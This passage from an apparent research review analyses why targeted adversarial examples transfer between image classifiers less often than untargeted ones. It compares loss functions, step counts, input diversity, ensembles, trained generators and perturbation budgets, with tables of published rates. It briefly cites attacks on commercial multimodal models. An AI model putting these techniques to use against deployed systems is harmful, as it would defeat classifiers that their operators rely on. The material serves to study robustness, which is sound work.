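The bound often guarantees little. Tramèr's linear and quadratic models were both accurate, yet their adversarial examples did not transfer to each other, so the largest disagreement can be close to 100%. The bound has been more useful for designing attacks. Zhao and colleagues' method, M3D, trains a network to generate perturbations that work on two surrogates, while training the surrogates to disagree on the perturbed images and stay accurate on clean ones. With surrogates that started from ResNet-50 and a perturbation budget of 16/255, the targeted transfer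 rate to VGG-19 was 71.3% with one fixed surrogate, 76.9% with two trainable ones and 92.4% when the surrogates were also trained to disagree. M3D and an earlier generator, TTP, caused victims to make errors at similar rates, so M3D's higher targeted transfer rate came mainly from a higher P(target class | wrong).

More recent bounds add a term for how sensitive an adversarial example is to small shifts. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability*, bound the expected loss on unknown victims by the sum of three main parts:

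- the worst average loss on the surrogates within a small neighbourhood of the example
- a measure of how much the surrogates and victims differ
- a sampling term that shrinks as the number of surrogates grows

*Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) has a bound of similar form. The sampling term limits what Zheng's theorem can guarantee in practice. If the neighbourhood's radius and the budget have the same numerical value, it takes more than 26,000 surrogates to bring that term below 1 for an image with 150,528 pixel values, and 1 is the maximum loss in the simplest version of the theorem. Zheng and colleagues analyse untargeted attacks and note that substituting the target label gives the targeted version. The algebra carries over, but the difference between surrogates and victims may be much larger for a targeted loss.

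Jiang, McDonagh and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Carrier Carry the Attack*, derived a lower bound specifically for targeted transfer. They assume an ideal classifier whose probabilities reflect what an image really shows. Let γ be the ideal probability of the target class minus that of its strongest rival, and let κ be a cap on the victims' average divergence from the ideal classifier. If γ is positive, the targeted transfer rate is at least 1 − 2κ/γ². The formula follows in three steps:

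1. If a victim does not choose the target class, its probabilities must differ from the ideal ones by at least γ in total.
2. By Pinsker's inequality, its divergence from the ideal classifier is then at least γ²/2.
3. By Markov's inequality, at most a share κ/(γ²/2) of victims can diverge that much.

With κ at 0.05, the bound guarantees a transfer rate of at least 60% when γ is 0.5 and 84% when γ is 0.8. But γ is positive only if the image shows the target class more clearly than anything else. Jiang and colleagues generate whole images, so they can put an object of the target class in the background. *Concept-based Adversarial Attack* (2025) likewise notes that strong visual features of the target class move an image into a region where classifiers agree. When a small perturbation leaves a dog looking like a dog, γ is negative and the bound gives no guarantee.

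### When the attack stops pushing

The loss function may also contribute to the gap. With cross-entropy, the push against each rival class is proportional to that class's probability, as in the dog example. *Logit Margin Matters* (Weng, Luo and colleagues, 2023) showed that the gradient therefore vanishes once the target class is well ahead. With two classes, a lead of 6 logits leaves the rival with a probability of 0.25%. In an untargeted attack, by contrast, the push against the true label gets stronger as the attack succeeds.

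Weng and colleagues tracked 50 targeted examples made on ResNet-50. With cross-entropy, the target class's lead grew rapidly in the first few steps and then levelled off. Examples made with a loss that kept the lead growing reached the target class on VGG-16 much more often. But the vanishing gradient cannot be the whole explanation for every attack. I-FGSM uses only the gradient's signs, which don't change when every entry shrinks by the same factor. The shrinkage matters more in attacks that add up gradients over several steps without rescaling them.

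### How much of the gap is avoidable

If the gap between untargeted and targeted transfer rates exists because there are many wrong labels and only one target class, it should grow with the number of labels and with how distant the target class is. The gap is unavoidable only if no perturbation within the budget makes both models predict the target class.

Attackers can reduce any gap between targeted and untargeted transfer that comes from overfitting to the surrogate. *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack* (2024) distinguishes the adversarial example that an attack finds from the most transferable one near the original image. Using more varied surrogates should bring the two closer together, while more steps on a single surrogate may not. Attackers can also avoid vanishing gradients by changing the loss. Extra steps should help, but only after that change. *Everywhere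 Attack* (2025) lists vanishing gradients and the need for many more steps among the special difficulties of targeted attacks.

Attacking several models at once can separate these possibilities. If a single perturbation produces the target class on all of them, then a transferable perturbation exists, and an attack on one model that fails to transfer to another has failed to find it. Liu and colleagues attacked the three ResNets and VGG-16 together, with targeted success rates of 90%, 87%, 83% and 99%. The four failure rates add up to 41%, so at least 59% of the images must have produced the target class on all four models. The RMSD was about 30, somewhat larger than in their single-surrogate tests, but increasing the perturbation had not helped those attacks.

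Later results at a smaller budget also suggest that most of the gap between ordinary convolutional networks is avoidable. With M3D, Zhao and colleagues reached targeted transfer rates of 92% to 94% from ResNet-50 to four other networks at 16/255, although they trained the generator on about 50,000 images. Against one adversarially trained ResNet-50, the rate was only 0.85%, but it rose to 22.8% when they doubled the budget, so 16/255 may often have been too small to reach the target class.

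## Experiments that change the attack

The low targeted rates of 2016 were measured with basic attacks on a single surrogate. Later experiments tested similar models at similar perturbation sizes but varied the attack's number of surrogates, number of steps, loss function and method of computing the gradient. If the targeted rate rises when only the attack changes, the attack caused part of the original gap.

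### Several surrogates at once

Liu and colleagues expected that a perturbation that fools several models would be more likely to fool one more. Their ensemble attack lowers the loss

L(x') = −ln[(p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + p₄)/4]

where p₁ to p₄ are the probabilities that four surrogates give to the target class. They left out each of their five models in turn, attacked the other four for 100 steps, and tested the examples on the model they had left out. The targeted transfer rate was 46% on ResNet-50, 43% on ResNet-101, 38% on ResNet-152, 24% on VGG-16 and 11% on GoogLeNet. The average was 32%, compared with 1.55% for single surrogates.

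The RMSD was about 30 instead of 23, but larger perturbations had not helped the single-surrogate attacks. Some of the improvement probably came from architectural similarity between surrogates and victims. Each ResNet victim had two other ResNets among its surrogates, while VGG-16 and GoogLeNet had no closely related surrogates.

A weakness in the loss may have held the rates down. If three surrogates give the target class a probability of 1 and the fourth gives it 0, the average is 0.75 and the loss is only 0.29, so fooling the fourth would reduce the loss little further. Success rates on individual surrogates ranged from 63% to 99%, so many examples failed on at least one of the four.

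Even with ensembles, a wide gap remained between targeted and untargeted transfer. Untargeted examples made on four surrogates fooled the fifth model at least 94% of the time, with an RMSD of only about 17.

### Stopping at 20 steps

Researchers typically ran targeted transfer attacks for 20 steps or fewer, as they did untargeted ones. In *On Success and Simplicity*, Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020) found that untargeted attacks converge that quickly but targeted attacks need far more steps. They used 1,000 ImageNet-style images with preassigned target classes, a perturbation budget of 16/255 and a step size of 2/255. A 300-step attack took about three seconds per image on one graphics card, so running time was no reason to stop early.

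The table shows their targeted transfer rates, in percent, for ordinary cross-entropy and for a "logit loss" that simply raises the target class's logit.

| Surrogate → victim | Cross-entropy, 20 steps | Cross-entropy, 300 steps | Logit loss, 20 steps | Logit loss, 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 → DenseNet-121 | 26.9 | 42.6 | 29.3 | 72.5 |
| ResNet-50 → VGG-16 | 17.3 | 30.4 | 24.0 | 62.7 |
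| ResNet-50 → Inception-v3 | 2.4 | 4.1 | 3.0 | 9.4 |
| DenseNet-121 → ResNet-50 | 13.1 | 19.4 | 17.2 | 43.7 |
| DenseNet-121 → VGG-16 | 7.7 | 10.9 | 13.5 | 38.7 |
| DenseNet-121 → Inception-v3 | 1.9 | 3.5 | 2.7 | 7.6 |
| VGG-16 → ResNet-50 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 3.3 | 11.2 |
| VGG-16 → DenseNet-121 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 3.6 | 13.2 |
| VGG-16 → Inception-v3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Inception-v3 → ResNet-50 | 0.6 | 2.4 | 0.8 | 2.9 |
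| Inception-v3 → DenseNet-121 | 0.8 | 2.9 | 1.2 | 5.3 |
| Inception-v3 → VGG-16 | 0.7 | 2.0 | 0.7 | 3.7 |

Switching to the logit loss helps more when the attack runs for more steps. From ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, the switch raises the transfer rate by 2.4 percentage points at 20 steps and by 29.9 points at 300. A comparison at only 20 steps would therefore have found little difference between the two losses on this pair.

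The extra steps did not raise the perturbation limit. With a step size of 2 and a limit of 16, every pixel value can reach its limit within 8 steps, so later steps mostly change which values go up and which go down.

More steps alone are not enough, since Liu's single-surrogate attacks had already run for 100 steps and converged. The attacks in the table also added three things to the basic loop, one of which made a large difference.

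### Momentum, translation and input diversity

The three additions work as follows:

- Momentum (MI) keeps a running total of past gradients and follows the sign of the total, which steadies the direction of the attack.
- Translation invariance (TI) blurs the gradient with a small kernel, a cheap substitute for averaging the gradients of many slightly shifted copies of the image.
- Input diversity (DI) resizes the image by a random amount and pads it at random before computing the gradient. The resizing and padding change from step to step.

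In the combined form that *Everywhere Attack* uses, each step is

gₖ₊₁ = gₖ + W ∗ ∇ₓL(T(x'ₖ), t)

x'ₖ₊₁ = clip( x'ₖ − α · sign gₖ₊₁ )

where T is the random resizing and padding, W ∗ is the blur and g is the running total.

When Zhao, Liu and Larson tried the additions separately, momentum or translation alone barely changed the poor targeted rate, while input diversity alone raised it substantially. All three together worked best. They argue that with input diversity, a perturbation has to produce the target class on a differently resized image at every step, so it cannot depend on details that affect the surrogate only at one exact alignment. This would also explain why long runs help, because 300 steps expose the perturbation to 300 random versions of the image. Momentum steadies the update direction but does not make it less specific to the surrogate.

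Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2021), in *On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations*, got a similar result from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 at 16/255. Plain PGD had a targeted rate of 1.4%, a momentum attack 3.4% and a version with input diversity 15.5%. Adding translation invariance to input diversity cut the rate to 2.1%. The blur kernel may have been too large. Translation invariance was designed for adversarially trained victims, and a smaller kernel, like the one Zhao, Liu and Larson chose, works better on ordinary victims.

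Input diversity doesn't help with every surrogate. In *The Scissors Effect*, Jiang and Chen (2026) ran untargeted momentum attacks at 16/255 against four ImageNet victims, with and without input diversity. From an ordinary ResNet-50, input diversity raised the average transfer rate from 44.0% to 58.6%. From an adversarially trained ResNet-50, it lowered the rate from 76.0% to 65.7%. As a candidate explanation, Jiang and Chen propose that resizing shifts the gradient by a similar amount on both kinds of model, but also averages out noise on an ordinary one. Adversarially trained models have little gradient noise to average out, so only the harmful shift remains. The paper's measurements of gradient variance support this explanation.

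### Why the logit loss keeps pushing

Write z_j for the logit of label j and p_t for the probability of the target class. The cross-entropy loss is

L = −ln p_t = −z_t + ln Σⱼ exp(z_j)

and its derivative with respect to the target logit is

∂L/∂z_t = −1 + exp(z_t)/Σⱼ exp(z_j) = −(1 − p_t).

The gradient with respect to the target logit therefore shrinks toward zero as p_t approaches 1. The logit loss, L = −z_t, leaves out the second term, so its derivative stays at −1 however confident the surrogate is.

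The fading of the gradient matters most when the attack adds gradients without rescaling them, as in the formula for g above. But the original momentum method divides each gradient by its own size before adding it, which cancels any uniform shrinkage. Zhao, Liu and Larson include this division in their description of momentum. If their code does the same, the gradient's shrinking size cannot be why the logit loss did better.

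The two losses also push in different directions. Following the cross-entropy gradient back to the pixels gives

∇ₓL = −Σ p_j (∇ₓz_t − ∇ₓz_j), summed over every label j except t.

The weights p_j come from the surrogate, and another model may give high probability to different classes. The logit loss depends only on the target logit, which it raises, and this could make the perturbation less specific to the surrogate. That would fit the finding that both losses succeeded equally well on the surrogate, but attacks using the logit loss gave the target class much higher confidence on the victim.

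Experiments give mixed results on whether lowering the scores of rival labels helps targeted transfer. In Zhao, Liu and Larson's tests, Carlini and Wagner's loss, which raises the target's score while lowering the strongest rival's, consistently transferred worse than the plain logit loss. A 2023 method called SH also lowers the scores of the true label and other high-scoring labels, but for those other labels it keeps only the part of the push that is perpendicular to the main push. *Everywhere Attack* tested both SH and the logit loss with ResNet-50 as the source model, and their average transfer rates across four victim models were 40.9% and 38.6%. Lowering rivals' scores may be harmless, or slightly useful, as long as it doesn't interfere with raising the target's.

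The better loss also depends on the target class. When Zhao, Liu and Larson targeted the label ranked second on the original image, cross-entropy reached 89.9% and the logit loss 83.8%. When they targeted the lowest-ranked label, cross-entropy reached 25.1% and the logit loss 52.8%. An untargeted attack usually ends at a high-ranked label, so cross-entropy's weakness with low-ranked labels would matter mainly for targeted attacks.

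### A ranking that reverses

In 2020, Maosen Li and colleagues proposed Po+Trip, a loss that counters the vanishing gradient more aggressively. It measures the distance to the target class in a curved space where distances grow rapidly near the edge. The target is placed near that edge, so the gradient grows as the attack approaches the target. A second term pushes the image away from its true class.

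Zhao, Liu and Larson compared this loss with the other two in an ensemble test. They used three ResNets and three networks of the Inception family, held out each in turn as the victim, and attacked the rest. The average targeted transfer rates were:

| Loss | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 51.6% | 87.7% |
| Po+Trip | 56.8% | 84.4% |
| Logit loss | 57.8% | 88.1% |

Po+Trip beat cross-entropy on all six victims at 20 steps but lost on all six at 100. An experiment that stopped at 20 steps would have shown a consistent improvement that reflects only faster progress at the start. Zhao, Liu and Larson suspect that Po+Trip's growing gradients make the attack overshoot.

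The ranking also depends on the surrogate. After 300 steps, Po+Trip had a higher transfer rate than cross-entropy from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 (54.7% versus 42.6%), but a lower one from DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50 (14.7% versus 19.4%).

An easy test can hide a difference between attacks, as a short one can. In this ensemble test, every victim was closely related to some of the surrogates, so cross-entropy and the logit loss both did very well at 100 steps and differed little. The logit loss was far ahead when the surrogates had no architecture in common with the victim.

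### Trained generators

A different kind of attack trains a neural network, called a generator, to produce the perturbations. Naseer and colleagues built one called TTP, for transferable targeted perturbations. They trained a separate generator for each target class, on 50,000 ordinary images and 1,300 photographs of that class. Training repeats these steps:

1. The generator turns a batch of ordinary images into altered ones. A light blur removes fine-grained noise, and clipping keeps each change within the budget.
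2. A surrogate with fixed weights processes the altered images and a batch of real photographs of the target class.
3. One part of the loss measures how much the surrogate's outputs for the two batches differ, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence in both directions. The same measure applies to altered versions of rotated, cropped or recoloured images.
4. Another part compares the pattern of similarities within each batch, so that the altered images resemble one another in the way that real members of the target class do.
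5. The generator's weights change to lower the total loss.

The generator is trained to make the surrogate respond to an altered image as it does to real photographs of the target class, which is more demanding than crossing the surrogate's decision boundary. Once trained, the generator needs only one pass per image. The method doesn't need class labels from the surrogate, and it also worked with a surrogate that had learned its features from unlabelled images.

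TTP's targeted transfer rate from ResNet-50 at 16/255 was 81.6% on DenseNet-121 and 78.2% on VGG-19. A generator trained to alter paintings did about as well on photographs, with 84.8% and 73.1%. In an ablation on a harder victim, matching the outputs more than doubled the rate of earlier generators. Adding the rotated, cropped and recoloured images raised the rate by another large amount, and matching the similarities within each batch then raised it a little further.

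Much of the apparent advantage of generators over step-by-step attacks came from weak baselines. Naseer and colleagues reported that Po+Trip, the best step-by-step attack in their main comparison, reached only 19.4% on DenseNet-121. Zhao, Liu and Larson found that on the same ten target classes, a 300-step logit attack reached 75.9%, close to the 79.6% of TTP, a generator-based attack. With four ResNets as surrogates, the logit attack reached 99.4% on DenseNet-121 and TTP reached 92.9%. The logit attack was also well ahead with these surrogates at the smaller perturbation budget of 8/255. Zhao, Liu and Larson suggest that TTP needs the larger budget because its perturbations rely on visible patterns of the target class.

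Using a separate generator for each target class is impractical with 1,000 classes. Some later generators take the target as an extra input, but *Everywhere Attack* notes that one network can handle only a limited number of targets. *Dual-Flow* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tries to handle many targets with a cascade of flow models, which transform an image gradually instead of in one pass. *Rethinking Target Label Conditioning in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) guides the generator with a two-dimensional array that describes the target class, because a label alone carries no visual detail. The resulting perturbations contain details such as a barometer's pointer.

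### Competition and local targets

The strongest recent step-by-step attacks make the surrogate harder to fool while the attack runs. Byun, Kwon and colleagues (2023) introduced this idea as competition, in which the perturbation has to produce the target class despite noise that pushes towards other classes, including the correct one. Their method, clean feature mixup (CFM), creates the noise by mixing features of other images in the batch into the surrogate's internal features. A perturbation that only just reaches the target class will fail under this noise, so the attack has to find a stronger pattern.

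*Enhancing Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples via Inverse Target Gradient Competition* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) runs an untargeted attack alongside the targeted one and uses its noise, whose gradients work against the targeted perturbation throughout. The method, called ITDS, also uses distance stretching, which moves the image's internal features deeper into the region of the target class and away from competing regions.

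In the paper's appendix, Li and colleagues tested the components on 2,000 images, with a ResNet-50 surrogate and eleven other models as victims. CFM's average success rate was 24.6% without input diversity and 46.0% with it, so input diversity, a simple resizing method from 2019, still accounts for a large share of a modern attack's success. Adding distance stretching raised the average to 53.7%, and the full ITDS method with input diversity reached 61.7%. ITDS took 5.7 seconds per image, compared with 0.42 for CFM with input diversity. Standard image-quality scores were almost the same for both and imply an RMSD of roughly 15, so the perturbations did not get larger.

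*Everywhere Attack* observes that models use different parts of an image to recognise the target class. An attack may therefore add marmoset features in one corner while the victim's decision depends on another. The method divides the image into 16 blocks and picks nine at random at each step. It makes nine extra images, each showing one block on a plain background, and pushes all nine and the full image towards the target class. With VGG-16 as the surrogate and cross-entropy as the loss, the share of ResNet-50's attention area that overlapped with the surrogate's rose from 38% to 65%.

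The method raised the average targeted rate for all six attacks tested, from all four surrogates. However, it processes ten images per step and the baseline processes only one, so some of the improvement may come from averaging more gradients. The attention maps cannot rule this out. A fair control would give the baseline ten randomly resized copies of the full image at each step.

Other attacks also vary the input. SIA cuts the image into blocks and applies a different random transformation to each, and BSR shuffles and rotates the blocks. Wang, Ge and colleagues put OPS in the same category. These methods combine well with competition. In Li and colleagues' tests with ResNet-50 as the source model, SIA alone averaged 59.7% on five victim models, and ITDS with SIA averaged 81.9%.

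### Where the gap remains

A better attack narrows the gap much more for some pairs of models than for others. The table gives targeted transfer rates, in percent, from *Everywhere Attack*, with ResNet-50 as the source model. All tests used a perturbation limit of 16/255 and 200 steps, and every row includes momentum, translation invariance and input diversity.

| Attack | DenseNet-121 | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | Swin transformer |
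|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 44.9 | 30.5 | 3.9 | 5.2 |
| Logit loss | 70.0 | 61.9 | 9.1 | 13.4 |
| Logit loss with local targets | 78.5 | 69.3 | 22.3 | 28.8 |
| CFM | 83.3 | 77.2 | 41.4 | 41.5 |
| CFM with local targets | 87.7 | 81.9 | 55.3 | 54.2 |

The untargeted rate for the same examples cannot exceed 100%, so the gap is at most 100% minus the targeted rate. With the last attack, the gap is at most 12.3 points on DenseNet-121 but could be as much as 44.7 points on Inception-v3. With four ResNets as surrogates, the logit attack reaches a targeted rate of 99.4% on DenseNet-121, so the gap is at most 0.6 points. For transfer between these networks, almost all of the early gap came from the attack.

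Adversarial examples made on ResNet-50 still transfer less often to transformers than to convolutional networks. With ITDS and input diversity, Li and colleagues got success rates of 94.6% on a DenseNet, 69.6% on Inception-v3, 44.4% on the vision transformer ViT and 23.6% on another, DeiT. Replacing input diversity with SIA raised the ViT rate to 71.7%, so these rates depend partly on the attack.

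The choice of surrogate also affects the transfer rate. ITDS with input diversity averaged 20.9% with VGG-16 as the surrogate, about a third of its average with ResNet-50. Zhao, Liu and Larson suggest that the skip connections in ResNets and DenseNets, which carry a layer's input past the next few layers, make it easier to find perturbations that transfer. Their results can't confirm this because the networks differ in many other ways.

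In the same paper, targeted transfer to Inception-v3 with the logit loss succeeded only 9.4% of the time from ResNet-50 but 85.5% of the time from an ensemble that included two other Inception networks. The ensemble test also used more surrogates and fewer steps, so it does not isolate the effect of architecture family. It does show that, for most images, perturbations within the budget can produce the target class on Inception-v3, and that the difficulty is in finding them from an unrelated model.

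Transfer rates can be low even when the surrogate and target share an architecture. Naseer and colleagues trained TTP on an ordinary ResNet-50 and tested it on other ResNet-50s that had been trained differently. The targeted rate was 73.1% on one trained with heavily altered photographs, 30.2% on one trained on images with artificial textures, and 0.6% on one trained on adversarial examples. A small amount of adversarial training for the surrogate can also improve targeted transfer.

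## Experiments that change the size of the perturbation

A large perturbation may succeed by damaging the picture rather than by exploiting a weakness that the models share. In an extreme case, a budget of 128/255 would let an attacker turn every photograph into the same grey rectangle. Each classifier would assign a single label to all of them, and the untargeted transfer rate would be close to 100% for any pair of models, even if they had nothing in common.

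At a perturbation budget of 16/255 the picture is still recognisable, so an experiment is needed to find out how much damage to the image contributes to the transfer rate. The obvious one is to repeat the same attacks with a smaller budget.

### Seven attacks at two budgets

Wang and colleagues varied the perturbation size in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*. They ran seven attacks on 500 images, using an ordinary ResNet-50 as the surrogate. They tested the adversarial examples on ConvNeXt-B, a modern convolutional network, and on two transformers, ViT-B and Swin-B. Six of the attacks are designed specifically for transfer. For example, BFA and P2FA attack the surrogate's internal features, AWT adjusts the surrogate's weights, and MEF searches for flat regions of the loss.

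The table gives transfer rates, in percent, averaged over the three victims. The last column shows how often the targeted examples at 16/255 produced the target class on the surrogate itself.

| Attack | Untargeted, 16/255 | Untargeted, 4/255 | Targeted, 16/255 | Targeted, 4/255 | Targeted on surrogate, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 6.2 | 2.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 99.4 |
| FAP | 17.1 | 5.7 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 73.0 |
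| P2FA | 30.2 | 5.5 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 64.4 |
| MEF | 49.4 | 8.6 | 1.6 | 0.0 | 61.8 |
| AWT | 50.2 | 8.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 13.6 |
| BFA | 51.4 | 6.9 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 27.0 |
| OPS | 71.9 | 14.3 | 11.7 | 0.3 | 100.0 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the usual test, an untargeted attack at 16/255, can overestimate genuine transfer. Their main stricter test is untargeted transfer at 4/255. They consider targeted transfer at 4/255 too strict to be useful, because almost every attack scores zero.

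### Is the drop a sign of damage?

A large budget can inflate the untargeted rate, but the fall from 71.9% to 14.3% is weak evidence that it did so here. A perturbation that exploits a feature the models share also has less effect as it shrinks. In Goodfellow's linear model, a quarter of the budget moves the score a quarter as far, which may be too little to change the label.

The targeted results support the same conclusion. General damage seldom produces the label the attacker chose, so most of OPS's targeted successes at 16/255 probably depend on something the models share. Yet these successes fell from 176 in 1,500 tests to 4 when the budget shrank, a much steeper drop than the untargeted one. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) also found that a targeted attack's success rate rose steeply with the budget. On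 three commercial models that take images and text, the rates were 4.0%, 28.3%, 60.0% and 80.0% at 4, 8, 16 and 32/255. We therefore can't count OPS's 14.3% as genuine transfer and the other 57.6 points as damage.

A perturbation budget of 16/255 does not by itself produce a high transfer rate. PGD, with the same budget as OPS, fooled the three victim models only 6.2% of the time.

Wang and colleagues' other evidence comes from changing the surrogate. When they ran PGD at 16/255 on a Swin-B trained on adversarial examples, the average untargeted rate was 78.5%. This average covers four victims instead of three, including an ordinary Swin-B, which has the surrogate's architecture. These differences don't explain the higher average, because the rate also rose on individual victims, from 8.8% to 68.0% on ConvNeXt-B and from 3.0% to 71.4% on ViT-B. Rates also vary among ordinary surrogates. OPS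 averaged 95.5% from an ordinary ConvNeXt-B, though again on a slightly different set of victims.

The PGD comparison kept the attack and the budget the same, so it shows that the choice of surrogate strongly affects the transfer rate, but not that the higher rate is an overestimate. Awad and colleagues found the same advantage for adversarially trained surrogates with another attack, MIG, so the advantage isn't limited to one Swin-B.

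Adversarial training may discourage a model from using fragile patterns, so that an attack on it has to change the object itself. Wang and colleagues mapped the pixel values to which each model's loss was most sensitive. In adversarially trained models, these were concentrated on meaningful parts of the image. Weakening a dog's features damages the picture, but it also attacks features that other classifiers use, and a high untargeted transfer rate could reflect either effect. A targeted test from the same Swin-B would be more informative, because making a dog less distinct doesn't make it look like a chosen target, such as an ostrich.

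The sensitivity maps of adversarially trained and ordinary models hardly matched. However, the maps use gradients at the original image, and a perturbation of 16/255 can change the image enough to change those gradients. The mismatch therefore does not necessarily mean that the 78.5% has little to do with shared weaknesses.

With a small budget, the attack may fail on the surrogate. Wang and colleagues used PGD at 4/255 to test transfer between an ordinary ResNet-50 and an adversarially trained one. The transfer rate was 0.4% from the ordinary model to the adversarially trained one and 5.6% in the opposite direction. They conclude that a shared architecture isn't enough for transfer. The 0.4% is good evidence for this, because PGD always succeeded on the ordinary model and a direct attack on the adversarially trained model succeeded 32.2% of the time, so the transfer rate could have been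 much higher. The 5.6% is harder to interpret, because about two-thirds of the examples made on the adversarially trained model didn't fool that model.

### Ten steps for a targeted attack

The targeted rates may also be too low because the attacks stopped early. Wang and colleagues' table of settings lists 10 steps of size ε/4 for both untargeted and targeted attacks on classifiers. They write that these attacks follow the settings of TransferAttack, the software behind Wang, Ge and colleagues' benchmark, but the benchmark uses 300 steps for targeted attacks.

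Five of the seven targeted attacks at 16/255 produced the target class on the surrogate for only 14% to 73% of images, as one would expect from short runs. Wang and colleagues argue that the low rates in their stricter tests mainly reflect poor transfer, not failed optimisation, because success on the surrogate often stayed high. It was high in the untargeted tests at 4/255, where every attack fooled the surrogate at least 94% of the time, but in the targeted tests at 16/255 it was high only for PGD and OPS. AWT's targeted transfer rate of 0.0% is hardly informative because the attack reached the target class on its own surrogate only 13.6% of the time.

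OPS always succeeded on the surrogate, but more steps might still have improved its transfer, as they did in Zhao, Liu and Larson's experiments. In the tests on commercial models, increasing the number of steps from 50 to 300 at 16/255 raised the success rate from 29.0% to 60.0%. The 60-point gap between OPS's untargeted and targeted rates may therefore be partly due to the settings.

### Very small perturbations

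Liu and colleagues had already tried much smaller perturbations in 2016. They lowered the learning rate of their untargeted attack from 4 to 0.125, which cut the average RMSD from about 23 to about 1.3. Every example still fooled its surrogate. Transfer to the other models ranged from 0% to 16% and averaged 7.9%, compared with about 80% for the large perturbations.

The small perturbations also showed a clearer difference between similar and dissimilar models. The untargeted rate averaged 11.5% between ResNets and 6.4% for all other pairs, whereas at an RMSD of 23 the averages were 81% and 79%. These figures are rough because they all come from the same 100 images. Still, a large perturbation can raise the rates for most pairs so much that similar and dissimilar models look alike. A small perturbation may therefore be more useful for learning which models share features, although an attacker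 would prefer a large one.

Wang and colleagues ran into the top of the scale when they tested purifiers, which try to remove a perturbation before the image reaches the classifier. They made untargeted examples through one purifier and tested them on eight others and on the undefended classifier. The average success rate was 80.4% at 4/255, 98.8% at 8/255 and 100% at 16/255. At the smallest budget, the rates ran from 58.0% to 96.2%, which gives some idea of which purifiers resist best. At the largest, all of them failed on every image. (These rates are higher than those between classifiers partly because every purifier fed the same ResNet-50.)

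### Equal budgets, unequal perturbations

Perturbations that reach the same L∞ limit can differ greatly in overall size. Take two examples with four values each:

- Changes of +16, +16, −16 and +16 have an L∞ norm of 16, an L2 norm of 32 and an RMSD of 16.
- Changes of +16, +4, −4 and 0 also have an L∞ norm of 16, but their L2 norm is about 17 and their RMSD about 8.5.

Standard attacks differ by about this much. *Measuring the Transferability of ℓ∞ Attacks by the ℓ2 Norm* (Chen, Tao and colleagues, 2021) reports that at a budget of 16, PGD usually produces an RMSD of about 7 and its momentum versions about 12. FGSM takes a single full-size step that moves nearly every value to the limit, so its RMSD is close to 16. On a 224 by 224 colour image, these RMSDs correspond to L2 norms of about 2,700, 4,700 and 6,200.

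In the linear model from the introduction, with weights of equal size, perturbations with these RMSDs could shift the score by at most 4.1, 7.1 and 9.4. Momentum can therefore have an advantage of up to 70% over plain PGD from the size of its perturbation alone.

Chen and colleagues attribute PGD's small RMSD to the gradient, which is large for a few pixels and tiny for most. That explanation fits an attack that moves each pixel in proportion to its gradient. But the sign-based loop moves every pixel value by a full step each time, so a value falls short of the limit mainly when its gradient changes sign and the attack moves it back. Momentum makes these reversals less common.

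To find out how much size matters, Chen and colleagues took seven update rules, including plain gradient descent, momentum and Adam, and ran them on four surrogates against nine victims. All attacks were untargeted with a budget of 16. They did three experiments:

1. They stopped every attack at the same loss on the surrogate. The rules that produced a larger RMSD generally transferred better, and the ranking was similar for all four surrogates.
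2. They added a term to the loss that rewards distance from the original image, and again stopped at a fixed cross-entropy loss. Both the RMSD and the transfer rate rose in every case.
3. They stopped every attack at an RMSD of 15. Almost all the rules then transferred about equally well.

The second experiment is the most convincing because it deliberately changes the size while holding the surrogate's loss fixed. The third has limited generality. An RMSD of 15 under a limit of 16 forces most values close to the limit, so the attacks differ mainly in the signs of the changes. All seven rules also use the same kind of gradient, so the result may not hold for attacks that compute the gradient differently.

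The same problem arises outside image classification. *Beyond the Efficiency-Efficacy Dilemma* (2026) compared FGSM and PGD on malware detectors, using a neural network as the surrogate and a random forest as the victim. FGSM transferred better at every perturbation budget, with a best rate of 52.9% against PGD's 45.2%, but PGD's perturbations were 21.4% smaller on average. The paper's significance tests indicate that FGSM's lead is unlikely to be due to chance, but they can't show that FGSM would still transfer better if the perturbations were the same size.

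### Size, visibility and transfer

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Good Practices in Evaluating Transfer Adversarial Attacks*, measured how visible the perturbations of 23 attacks were, all at 16/255. They used 5,000 images that four models labelled correctly, and several measures of image quality. Three of them are:

- Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) is a logarithmic version of RMSD, which is about 255 / 10^(PSNR/20).
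- SSIM compares local brightness, contrast and structure, and equals 1 for identical images.
- LPIPS compares the features that a neural network extracts from the two images, and equals 0 for identical images.

The table shows seven of the attacks, with RMSD calculated from the average PSNR. The last column is the average of the untargeted transfer rates from ResNet-50 to Inception-v3, DenseNet-121 and VGG-19.

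| Attack | RMSD | SSIM | LPIPS | Untargeted transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 10.0 | 0.714 | 0.175 | 65.3% |
| Input diversity (DI) | 10.2 | 0.713 | 0.176 | 89.3% |
| AA | 11.9 | 0.665 | 0.246 | 56.5% |
| IAA | 12.1 | 0.671 | 0.205 | 96.5% |
| ILA | 12.5 | 0.625 | 0.223 | 86.5% |
| Momentum (MI) | 14.6 | 0.576 | 0.290 | 73.2% |
| RFA | 15.1 | 0.751 | 0.226 | 70.8% |

Perturbation size alone does not determine the transfer rate. Momentum made the perturbation nearly 50% larger than PGD's and raised the transfer rate by 8 points. Input diversity raised it by 24 points with almost no increase in size, although it averaged five gradients per step. AA, which changes the surrogate's internal features without regard to the label, made larger perturbations than PGD but transferred less often. Chen and colleagues' finding therefore applies much better to changes in the update rule, such as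 momentum, than to changes in how the attack obtains its gradient.

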